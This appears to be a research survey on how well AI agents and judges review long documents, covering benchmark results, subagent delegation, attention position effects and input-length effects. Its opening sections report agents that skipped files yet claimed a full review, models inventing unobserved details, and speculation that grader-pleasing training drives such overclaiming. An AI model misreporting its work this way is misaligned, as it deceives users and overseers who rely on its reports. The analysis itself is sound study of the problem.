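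Agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when every line needed to recognise the defect had entered the context, and 1.8% otherwise. They reported 50.2% overall, which implies that the full evidence entered the context for about 60 defects in every 100. Of the roughly 50 in every 100 that agents missed, about 40 were defects whose evidence they had not fully read, and about 10 were defects whose evidence they had. Opening was therefore the weak step of the four-step chain here, at about 0.60, against 0.83 for using and reporting combined. The unread defects might also have been harder to spot, so full reading would not necessarily recover 83% of them.

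Agents also miss defects in files they have read, but for a different reason. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a defective proof step and asked it to sign off on the proof. When it approved the proof, it corrected the defective step in its restatement, replacing the weak condition in the file with the stronger one that the standard argument uses. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the defective step had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation of the reports, that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file. Some defects may also have been lost later, when agents condensed their findings into a one-page brief.

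### Requiring or forbidding subagents

Splitting a folder among several subagents is an obvious remedy. In the main test, agents could choose whether to delegate, so any difference between runs with and without subagents might have come from the task or the model. Smyth and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. In 600 runs, they told the agents to use subagents for substantial parts of the work, and in another 600, they told them to do everything themselves. The files and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

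| Outcome | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Every model read more and reported more defects when it had to delegate. Claude Opus 5 reported 95.7% of the planted defects, up from 69.7%, and Claude Sonnet 5 reported 53.7%, up from 27.7%. GPT-5.6-terra benefited least, and 64 of its 100 delegated reviews were still incomplete.

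Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. This is right for the incomplete reviews: almost all of them misled the user, and in the Claude family the misleading share rose significantly. But a user who doesn't know which reviews are incomplete cares more about the share of all reports that are misleading, which fell by a third (last row).

The rise in the Claude family may also have an innocent explanation. The number of incomplete Claude runs fell from 159 to 85, and the number with an admission fell from 56 to 10. Delegation may have completed many of the reviews whose gaps the agent would otherwise have admitted, leaving a larger share of misleading reports among the runs that stayed incomplete. A main agent may also know less about what its subagents skipped, and so have less to admit. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement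 that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

### Why agents stop early and claim otherwise

Leaving files unopened can be reasonable. A human auditor with 100 files would not read them all with equal care, and a targeted search can be a better use of time than reading a long table of constants. Selective reading could explain many of the unopened files in OverclaimBench, since the tasks asked for a brief on the main risks. But it cannot explain the 409 reports that falsely claimed a full review. The prompt invited agents to describe their method, so an agent that had deliberately searched selectively could have said so.

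Agents might also make false claims because they lose track of which files they have opened, but this is probably not the main cause. It is plausible for a run that opened 175 of 221 files, but much less so for one that opened a single proof. A large gap is harder to overlook, so false claims should become rarer as the gap grows. Yet runs that had read less than a tenth of the folder claimed a full review about as often as runs that had read nearly all of it.

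Another possibility is that models learn to save effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, provides some evidence from the model's internal activity, which researchers translated into short descriptions using a tool. In one case, a user asked for an exhaustive search of a knowledge base, but the model made one tool call, said that no relevant papers existed and stopped. The descriptions referred to a token budget running out, although a counter in the conversation showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. In a long code-optimisation session, the descriptions referred to tiredness at the points where the model decided to wind down. The model's visible text mentioned neither the token budget running out nor tiredness. Anthropic calls both patterns recurring but warns that the tool can invent content and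 that its descriptions don't establish what the model was acting on.

*Termination Lag* (2026) reports that coding agents often keep working after their patch is already correct, which fits poorly with a general preference for less work. Agents may instead be bad at judging when a task is done, so that they sometimes stop too early and sometimes too late. Reviews may be especially prone to early stopping because they have no equivalent of a failing test to show that work remains, though neither study tested that idea.

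Smyth and colleagues think the most likely cause is training that rewards the appearance of success. A grader who sees only the final report can't tell a thorough review from a confident description of one, and may score the confident description above a report that admits gaps. Training would then reward false claims directly. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. The grader would then have had no false claims to penalise, and the model could have learned to claim completion out of habit, even on longer tasks where the work was unfinished. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, which supports the first explanation.

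Anthropic's card describes a related experiment. In some coding environments used for training, the model's internal activity often represented that a grader would score its work. When researchers suppressed that representation, the model said less often that it was following the user's instructions, and its reward fell. So a model makes at least some statements about its own conduct partly to please a grader. But Anthropic describes the effects as mostly superficial, ran the experiment on a somewhat different version of the model, and did not measure whether the statements were false.

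An agent might leave files unopened to save effort and then claim to have read them to appear successful, so both explanations can apply to the same run. OverclaimBench can't establish how much either contributes, because it tests finished models without varying their training or the effort that reading takes. It also can't distinguish the two versions of the training explanation, because they predict the same reports. Smyth and colleagues identify false claims by comparing the report with the record of tool calls, so their count doesn't depend on whether the agent meant to deceive.

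Earlier attempts to train this behaviour away have been limited in scope. OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. That addresses situations like those in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), where agents faced broken tools or inaccessible files and sometimes reported success with fabricated results. The OverclaimBench tasks were long but possible, and the GPT-5.6 models, which came after this intervention, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

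### What the laboratories report

Developers have found false completion claims in their own models' ordinary work, at much lower rates. Anthropic used Claude to look for clear problems in 886 of its staff's everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 16 (1.8%), the model had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one, it rebuilt a revenue report, ran only static checks and told the user that the result was "verified end-to-end". The user ran it immediately and it failed. In three other cases, the model invented details it never observed, including a security flaw it described after opening a test session and doing nothing in it.

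The 1.8% isn't comparable with the 39% of Claude Fable 5's OverclaimBench runs that contained a false claim of full review. Most everyday requests don't involve reading hundreds of files, and Anthropic looked for conspicuous mistakes but didn't compare what the model read with what it reported line by line. A reviewer skimming a transcript could easily miss that an agent had skipped 22 of 100 files.

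Tests of diligence can also be too short to reveal the problem. Mythos 5 correctly answered all but one of Anthropic's questions that required tracing calls through several files of code. Yet Fable 5, which has the same weights, left files unopened in more than half of its OverclaimBench runs. Anthropic cautions that its diligence tests are simple and short, so they are less predictive of behavior on the long tasks where such failures are most likely.

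OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, and lists overclaiming success among the model's misbehaviours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the largest category of misbehaviour occurred in about a quarter of a percent of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees. Like Anthropic's figure, this one describes everyday coding, and long reviews may be a small part of that.

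Newer models appear to do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in automated audits the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. In OpenAI's simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure covers all kinds of serious misbehaviour, so the drop in false claims of completion may have been larger or smaller.

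## Where content stands in the input

When an agent opens a file, the text enters its context, but the model may still use some passages better than others. If the difference depends on where the passages are in the input, it is called a position effect. A critic with a strong position effect may catch a wrong figure on page 2 but miss the same figure on page 20.

### How attention divides its weight

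A language model processes text in many layers, and most layers contain several attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the key of each token in the text so far, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. This gives each of those tokens a score, s. The softmax formula turns the scores into weights:

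wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Finally, the head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is what the current token receives from the rest of the text. Because the weights always add up to 1, a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others.

Suppose one relevant token scores 8 and n irrelevant tokens (distractors) all score 0. The relevant token's weight is then e⁸ / (e⁸ + n), where e⁸ is about 2,981. The weight is 0.75 with 1,000 distractors, 0.23 with 10,000, and 0.03 with 100,000. The formula is exponential in the score, though, so a moderately higher score makes up for a much longer text. With 100,000 distractors, a score of about 12.6 brings the weight back to 0.75.

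Real models have many heads and layers, so one head can find a passage and heads in later layers can work with what it found. Training on long inputs can also teach a model to give relevant tokens higher scores. But some real distractors are more relevant than others, and a paragraph on the same subject may score almost as high as the right one.

The formula does not include position, so the relevant token gets the same weight at the start, in the middle or at the end of the input. Any position effect must therefore have another source.

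### Lost in the middle

The best-known position effect comes from an experiment with models that are now obsolete. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the closest matches a search system could find that didn't contain it. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer.

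Accuracy usually followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the answer was at the start or end of the input and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20%. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages, when it answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory. Given only the right passage, it answered 88.3% correctly. Versions of the same models with larger context windows were no better at using the passages.

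Liu and colleagues also tested plain lookup. They gave the models up to 300 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, but several other models had trouble with pairs in the middle. The request normally came after the list, so a model processed every pair before it had the code to look for. When the researchers put the request both before and after the list, the models became nearly perfect, but the same change barely helped with the Wikipedia questions.

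### Why the middle can lose influence

In models like GPT, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. Every later token can therefore attend to the first one, but no other token can attend to the last. Each layer also adds its output to the token's existing representation. This "residual connection" lets a token keep much of its own information.

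These two features can produce a U shape regardless of the text. Suppose a model has two layers and reads three tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. With attention alone, the third token draws 61% of its information from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. If each layer instead keeps half of what the token carried and takes the other half from attention, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token contributes least.

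In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) analyses this kind of model for long inputs and many layers, and concludes that the U shape exists before any training. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) let the balance between attention and residual connection vary from layer to layer, and compared the result with the measured influence of input tokens in trained models. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, their version came about 85% closer to the measurements than earlier ones.

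Models also need a way to represent word order, and some methods favour recent text. ALiBi, which one of the models in the 2023 experiment used, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the token's distance. If the penalty is 0.01 per token in the example with 1,000 distractors, the relevant token gets a weight of 0.97 at the end of the input, 0.17 in the middle and 0.001 at the start.

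Another proposed cause is the attention sink, a tendency to give the first few tokens a large attention weight whatever they contain, which leaves less for other passages. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to three interacting components. Each component is unnecessary in at least one other model that still has a sink, so there is probably no single mechanism to repair.

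Training can change this pattern. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributed the loss in the middle to training that seldom requires models to use information there. The researchers trained a small model on questions about short segments of inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the loss became much smaller. The U shape was not universal even in 2024. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models mostly favoured the most recent text and often did better in the middle than at the start.

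Uneven attention may not be the whole problem either. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by an automated research system, reports tests on an old Llama-2 model that strongly favours the end of its input. Sorting the documents once, so that those receiving the most attention came last, raised the model's accuracy from 36% to 47%. Correcting the attention for position before sorting raised it to 56%, but sorting five times without the correction raised it to 71%.

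### Question answering with newer models

Position effects in question answering have since become small. In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues repeated the 2023 design with eight newer models and four languages in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They gave the models 20 documents with each question and put the one containing the answer in one of five positions. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for models that answered without extended reasoning.

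| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Average of all eight models | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The gap between the best and worst positions averages 4.1 points over all models and languages. Even that may overstate the effect, because chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five results. With 500 questions per language, GPT-5.2's 2.1-point gap in English is about ten questions, so position may not affect it there at all. But most of the models' curves had a slight U shape, which chance would be unlikely to produce so often.

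When two DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy hardly depended on where content stood in the input. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which one of the models did better with reasoning than without. In about two thirds of these, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or to pick out the most relevant one.

The improvement since 2023 is probably real, but some of the fall from more than 20 points to about 4 may come from an easier test. Liu and colleagues used distractors that closely matched the question, while Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset, which makes them easier to dismiss.

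### Finding errors

The evidence on critiquing, which is a different task, is less reassuring. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. Some were simple, such as the date 30 February. Others required comparison, such as a growth rate given as 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in a table. The prompt described 15 types of error and asked for every instance, without pointing to any passage. The best model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of only 0.48.

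He and colleagues then divided the documents into three parts and scored the models on each. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 7.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 9.3 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.6 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
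| Average of all nine models tested | 7.1 | 6.5 | 10.4 |

The paper concludes that errors in the middle are the hardest to find. That is true of six of the nine models, but on average errors in the middle are barely harder to find than errors at the beginning. Errors at the end are easier to find by a much clearer margin. GPT-4o is missing from this comparison.

It is also unclear what the scores measure. They can't be Qwen3-14B's recall in the three parts of the benchmark documents, because it found 37.5% of the errors overall. They may come from a harder subset. The parts also contained different errors, so the middle could have had more of the difficult ones.

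Moving the same fault through a text avoids that last problem. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) moved each of 15 real security flaws in steps of 500 characters through files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters, filling the rest of the file with code from the same project. The prompt named the type of flaw to look for. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 did well at the beginning of the larger files and badly towards the end, with no special weakness in the middle. When models named the wrong line in these files, they tended to name an early one. Guessing early lines will find some early flaws by luck, which may explain part of the effect.

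*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of nearly identical answers, 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long. One answer in each pair contained a false or harmful statement where the other had a sound one. GPT-4o picked the sound answer least reliably when the fault was in the middle. A reward model that returns only a number did best when the fault was near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from the model's training pairs, in which both texts begin with the same user request and differ only afterwards.

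Models can also be weakest at the beginning of a document. In *The Sum of All Summaries* (2026), models had to decide which statements in a document were important. Their mistakes were concentrated in the first third, where they mostly erred by missing important statements. A user can't assume that a critic will neglect the middle, or any other particular part, without testing it on the kind of text it will review.

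The newest judges tested so far show little effect of position, though the texts were very short. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, gave seven models two copies of a Wikipedia extract of at most 19 sentences. The copies differed in one sentence, where the researchers had inserted "not", swapped "and" with "or", or replaced a name, place or date. Each model scored the similarity of the copies from 0 to 100.

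When the altered sentence was in the first half rather than the second, GPT-4o gave scores up to 5.3 points lower and Gemma 4 gave scores up to 6.0 points lower. The difference was about one point at most for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three GPT-5.6 models. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 showed the difference even in extracts of five sentences or fewer, so a long context can't be the cause. These two judges may have detected the change in either place but lowered the score more when it came early.

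The effect also depended on the instructions. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the prompt's descriptions of what scores in each of four bands should mean, Gemma 4's difference for inserted negations fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. Filling the extract with unrelated sentences reversed the direction of GPT-4o's effect for two of the three kinds of change. A measurement from one prompt and one type of document may therefore not hold for another.

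### Searching without a question

A prompt that asks a question gives the model more to search for than a prompt that asks for criticism. A question about rail passenger numbers shares words and meaning with the passage that answers it, so attention can give that passage a high score. The prompt "Find the errors" has nothing in particular in common with a sentence that contains a wrong number, and the wrong number looks like all the other numbers.

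Many errors can be found only by comparing parts of the input. A report with 200 figures has 19,900 pairs of figures, and any pair might conflict. Causal masking adds to the difficulty because the model cannot use the second figure in a pair while processing the first. It can detect a conflict only when it reaches the second figure or writes its review. If no question raises the attention scores of the relevant passages, small advantages of position may matter more.

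Some evidence fits this explanation. On whole documents with examples in the prompt, He and colleagues found that small models caught an average of 28.5% of the errors when one prompt covered all 15 types, and 36.7% when each type had its own prompt. Precision fell from 36.9% to 15.8%, so the separate prompts also produced many more false alarms. But separate prompts give a model 15 passes through the document, and repetition alone might explain the extra errors caught. The printed results for documents split into pieces point the other way, but they contradict the paper's own summary, and their labels may be swapped.

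Reasoning also seems to help less evenly across positions when there is no question. It nearly removed the position effect from DeepSeek's question answering, but in the financial documents it raised Qwen3-14B's score by 13 points at the beginning and only 1 point in the middle. A model with a question can reread the documents for the answer, while a critic has to decide where to look again. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ.

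Other results don't fit the idea that position matters less when a model knows what to look for. The 2023 models had a question and still showed a large position effect. Models that looked for security flaws knew the type of flaw and still neglected the end of the file. The latest similarity judges had no question and showed almost no position effect. Differences between the models could explain these results at least as well.

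| Study | Task | What the prompt specified | Among the models tested | Weakest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Answer from up to 30 passages | The question | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Middle |
| Li and colleagues | Answer from 20 documents | The question | GPT-5.2 | Middle, slightly |
| Sovrano and colleagues | Find a security flaw | The type of flaw | GPT-4o | End |
| He and colleagues | List all errors | 15 possible types | Qwen3-14B | Usually the middle |
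| Aksoy and colleagues | Score the similarity of short texts | What counts as similar | GPT-5.6 Sol | Little or no effect in most models |

One model, Qwen3-8B, appears in both the question-answering test of October 2026 and the financial benchmark. Without reasoning, its accuracy on Chinese questions varied by 4.5 points with position, and its score for finding errors varied by 3.1 points. Finding errors was therefore no more sensitive to position in absolute terms. The 3.1-point gap is large in relative terms, however, because the scores were so low. The model's score was about 50% higher at the end than in the middle.

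The same models can show a different pattern when the task changes. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, found that accuracy on word-level and paragraph-level tasks was lowest in the middle of the input, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence. The researchers attribute this to surface clues such as repeated words, rather than to how precisely the prompt describes the target.

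A clean comparison would test one model with two prompts on the same documents and planted errors, moving each error through several positions while the surrounding text stays fixed. One prompt would ask a question that leads to the faulty sentence, such as whether the passenger growth in the text agrees with the table. The other would ask for all errors. If the lack of a question causes the position effect, recall should depend on position much more under the second prompt. If recall varies equally with position under both, the cause is more likely to lie in the model or the text.

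The questions must not be too easy, because if a model answers 98% of them correctly wherever the error is, its accuracy can't vary enough to reveal a position effect. The test also needs error-free copies of the documents, to show whether the model simply raises more objections to some parts than to others.

Such an experiment would also have to be fairly large. With 400 errors at each position and recall near 50%, each recall figure has a standard error of 2.5 points. The experiment would measure how much the gap in recall between two positions differs from one prompt to the other. That difference has a standard error of about 5 points if the four recall figures are independent, so it would have to be about 10 points or more to stand out clearly from chance. Using the same errors throughout should make smaller differences detectable. None of these studies made such a comparison, and none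 tested how position affects the strongest current models when they search long documents for unspecified errors.

### Preferring the first or second answer

Judges that compare two answers may prefer whichever comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. Researchers also call this position bias. Swapping the answers and asking again exposes this preference, but not a position effect within each answer, because a fault in the middle of one stays there after the swap.

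The order of alternatives can strongly affect a model even if it uses documents equally well wherever they appear. Li and colleagues also ran multiple-choice tests in which they moved the correct answer among options A to D. GPT-5.2's accuracy in Chinese varied by 20.8 points depending on the position of the correct option, compared with 2.7 points when the researchers moved a document.

Averaging over both orders of a pair of answers cancels a judge's preference for the first answer, but it can also hide part of the effect of where a fault is located. Suppose a judge detects 80% of faults near the end of an answer and 50% of faults in the middle, and picks the first answer whenever it detects nothing. Over both orders, half of those default picks are right, so the judge picks the sound answer 90% of the time for faults near the end and 75% for faults in the middle. The 30-point gap in detection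 becomes a 15-point gap in accuracy, and the judge picks wrongly for only a quarter of the faults in the middle, even though it misses half of them.

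## How the length of the input changes the verdict

A 50-page report may be harder to judge than a 2-page one simply because it is longer, or because it contains more claims to check and more ways to go wrong. The remedy depends on the cause. If length itself is the problem, shortening or splitting the input should help, but that won't make up for a judge's poor grasp of the subject.

### The same problem with more text around it

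Researchers can isolate the effect of length by adding irrelevant text to a problem that a model can already solve. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* did this with school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, short programming problems and a task that required adding three of 50 listed variables. Each input began with the evidence and ended with the question, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between.

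In the separate recitation test, the model had to reproduce the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. These are some of the results for two small open models, in per cent:

| Model and task | Correct answers: no filler | Correct answers: 30,000 tokens of filler | Exact recitations: no filler | Exact recitations: 30,000 tokens of filler |
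|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 63.2 | 39.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adding variables | 96.0 | 11.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 87.8 | 75.5 | 99.1 | 89.0 |
| Mistral-7B, adding variables | 68.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-7B, programming | 34.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 91.0 |

The paper's main claim is that performance drops by 13.9 to 85 percentage points even with perfect retrieval. But the 85-point drop is in the second row, where recitation also got worse. The multiple-choice row and Mistral's variables row are better evidence because recitation changed little or not at all there. Even so, a model that can recite a passage when told to may not consult it when solving the problem.

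The essays might also have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy still fell by at least 7 points on every task. They then blocked attention to the filler, so the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points, and Llama's score for adding variables fell from 97% to 47%. Diluted attention can't explain this result, because blocked tokens take no share of the attention weights, but the evidence was still 30,000 positions away from the question.

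To remove that distance, the researchers put all the blank space first, then the evidence, then the question. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points. The models could attend to the blank tokens again in this version, so no single test removed both the filler and the distance. But together the tests show that neither is necessary for the loss. The researchers suspect that models acquire a bias in training that makes them worse at handling tokens in some positions.

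One example looks much like a bad review, because the model wrote that a value was missing just after writing it down. The task was to find x3, given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 blank tokens before the question, the model correctly calculated that x2 equals 100. Three steps later, it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and that x3 therefore could not be determined.

Larger models were much less sensitive to blank filler. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on arithmetic and at most about 3 on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on arithmetic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong form. The researchers didn't test recitation in these three models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so the claim about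 perfect retrieval is based on two small models.

One remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence, then give it a new, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's arithmetic score from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to its 70.6% without filler. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a standard set of long-document questions, and at 128,000 tokens it gained nothing on one of the two question types.

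This remedy works only if the model can tell which evidence is relevant. It can do this when a prompt asks for x3, but a critic looking for every fault in a manuscript would have to copy out all of it.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, on tasks that stayed the same while the input grew. In its most realistic test, models answered 306 questions about past conversations, once from the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, even when it could reason at length before answering. Chroma develops retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models handle long inputs badly.

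Some errors were again false claims that information was missing. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. Chroma attributes much of the Claude models' drop in performance on the long version to this kind of caution.

With the full history, the models also had to find the relevant parts and ignore similar ones, so this comparison doesn't measure length alone. In a simpler test, Chroma hid one sentence in a long text and asked models about it. Accuracy fell faster with length when the question and the sentence were less alike in meaning. It also fell when the text contained similar but wrong answers, such as writing advice from a professor when the question was about a classmate's advice. A critic told only to find errors often faces both difficulties.

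### Reward models that gave no valid answer

Reward models choose between answers, so length could affect them differently from models that answer questions. Tang and colleagues built Long-RewardBench to test this on inputs of up to about 128,000 tokens. Each of its 1,900 items has a question, a long source text and two to four answers. In 1,000 items, the reward model must pick the better of two answers and explain its choice, and in the other 900 it must rank the answers. The tasks include summaries, citations, code, safety and questions about documents.

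Tang and colleagues scored the answers with automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference summary, rather than having people label them. They produced many of the worse answers by cutting source text from the model's input or adding distracting text to it.

The table shows how often some of the reward models picked the better of two answers, rounded to the nearest per cent. The trained versions come from a method that Tang and colleagues developed.

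| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 49 | 58 | 57 | 65 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61 | 57 | 60 | 64 | 70 | 81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 60 | 45 | 33 | 46 | 37 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65 | 55 | 27 | 17 | 19 | 1 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, trained | 65 | 55 | 55 | 48 | 53 | 74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 | 48 | 35 | 23 | 45 | 25 |
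| Qwen3-8B, trained | 60 | 52 | 56 | 53 | 65 | 87 |

Random choices would score about 50%, which is above the weak results that Tang and colleagues describe as nearly random. A score near zero means that the model almost never gave a valid answer. Gemma 2's context window holds about 8,000 tokens, so its scores of zero from 16K onwards don't measure its judgment. The score is roughly v × a, where v is the share of items with a valid answer and a is the accuracy on those items. Llama's 33% at 32K could mean that it gave valid answers on 66% of the items but was only guessing, or that it gave valid answers on 40% and was right on 82% of those. The table doesn't show which happened, but Tang and colleagues found many answers that weren't in the required format, and they attribute the scores below chance to these.

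Gemini and Qwen2.5-72B score higher on longer inputs, but longer inputs are unlikely to be easier to judge. The mix of tasks changes with length. Questions about a single document make up 4% of the benchmark's items at 4K and 45% at 128K. Safety items make up 24% at 4K, and there are none above 16K. Comparing scores at different lengths therefore mixes the effects of length and subject matter.

The training method has two stages. In the first, software picks out the parts of the source that matter for the verdict. A strong model judges the answers from those parts alone, which makes its verdict more reliable. The software then puts the irrelevant parts back, and the reward model learns to give the same verdict on the full-length input. The second stage targets explanations that contradict the verdict. Several models score each answer separately, and the reward model learns to prefer explanations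 that fit the majority's verdict. The whole process took at most 36 hours on eight graphics processors.

Con-J-Qwen2-7B's average over the six lengths rose from 30.7% to 58.4%, and its score on an ordinary short benchmark barely changed. But at 16K to 64K it rose only to about 50%, so it may mostly have learned to give a valid answer. There is clear evidence of good choices only at 128K.

A separate experiment suggests that the trained model's scores carry useful information. Tang and colleagues used the trained model to choose between two answers from a second model, then trained the second model on the chosen answers. This improved the second model's performance on long documents, while an ordinary reward model did not provide effective guidance.

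*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) repeated the test with newer systems and distinguished wrong judgments from failures to answer. On 243 items from Long-RewardBench, GPT-5.6 scored about 81% at every length. Two specialised judging models, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, scored about 46% overall and 0% at 64K tokens, because they rejected most inputs longer than their 32,000-token windows. On the items they answered, they scored 73.8% and 70.4%. A small model, Kev-4B, did get worse with length, losing about 20 points between 4K and 8K. It scored 44.4% at 64K, but that was only four correct answers out of nine.

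Truncation also explains only part of the weakness of language models that judge code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were less accurate when their prompts had to be truncated, but most of them were still less accurate than the best judge on prompts that fit completely.

### Long reports with expert grades

The source is long in Long-RewardBench, but the text under review can also be long. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which compares judges' verdicts with those of human experts. Its texts average about 9,250 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, chains of reasoning and medical reviews. Depending on the dataset, judges score single texts, compare pairs or rank several texts.

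Chen and colleagues gave each judge only the task and the text, or added a rubric, reference material such as a model answer, or both. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
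| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 54.6 | 55.9 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.8 | 51.1 | 54.8 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.1 | 53.2 | 47.9 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.9 | 43.0 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
| Average | 53.3 | 55.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

The overall mean is 56.4%, which Chen and colleagues call only slightly above the random baseline of 50%. That baseline is too high for most of the datasets because of how Chen and colleagues treat ties. They convert scores and rankings into pairwise preferences and count a preference as correct only if it matches the experts' exactly. If the experts slightly prefer report A and the judge gives both reports an 8, the judge is marked wrong. A judge that ties 40% of the pairs and guesses on the rest would get 30% right, assuming the experts never tie. They also count refusals and inputs that overflow the context window as wrong.

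With no aid, Qwen3-Max judged a set of 640 research reports better than chance, though still not well. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.27 with the experts' ranking. Without ties or failed outputs, a correlation of that size would mean that it ordered about 63% of the pairs correctly. The correlation matters because the model's score of 43%, taken alone, looks worse than guessing.

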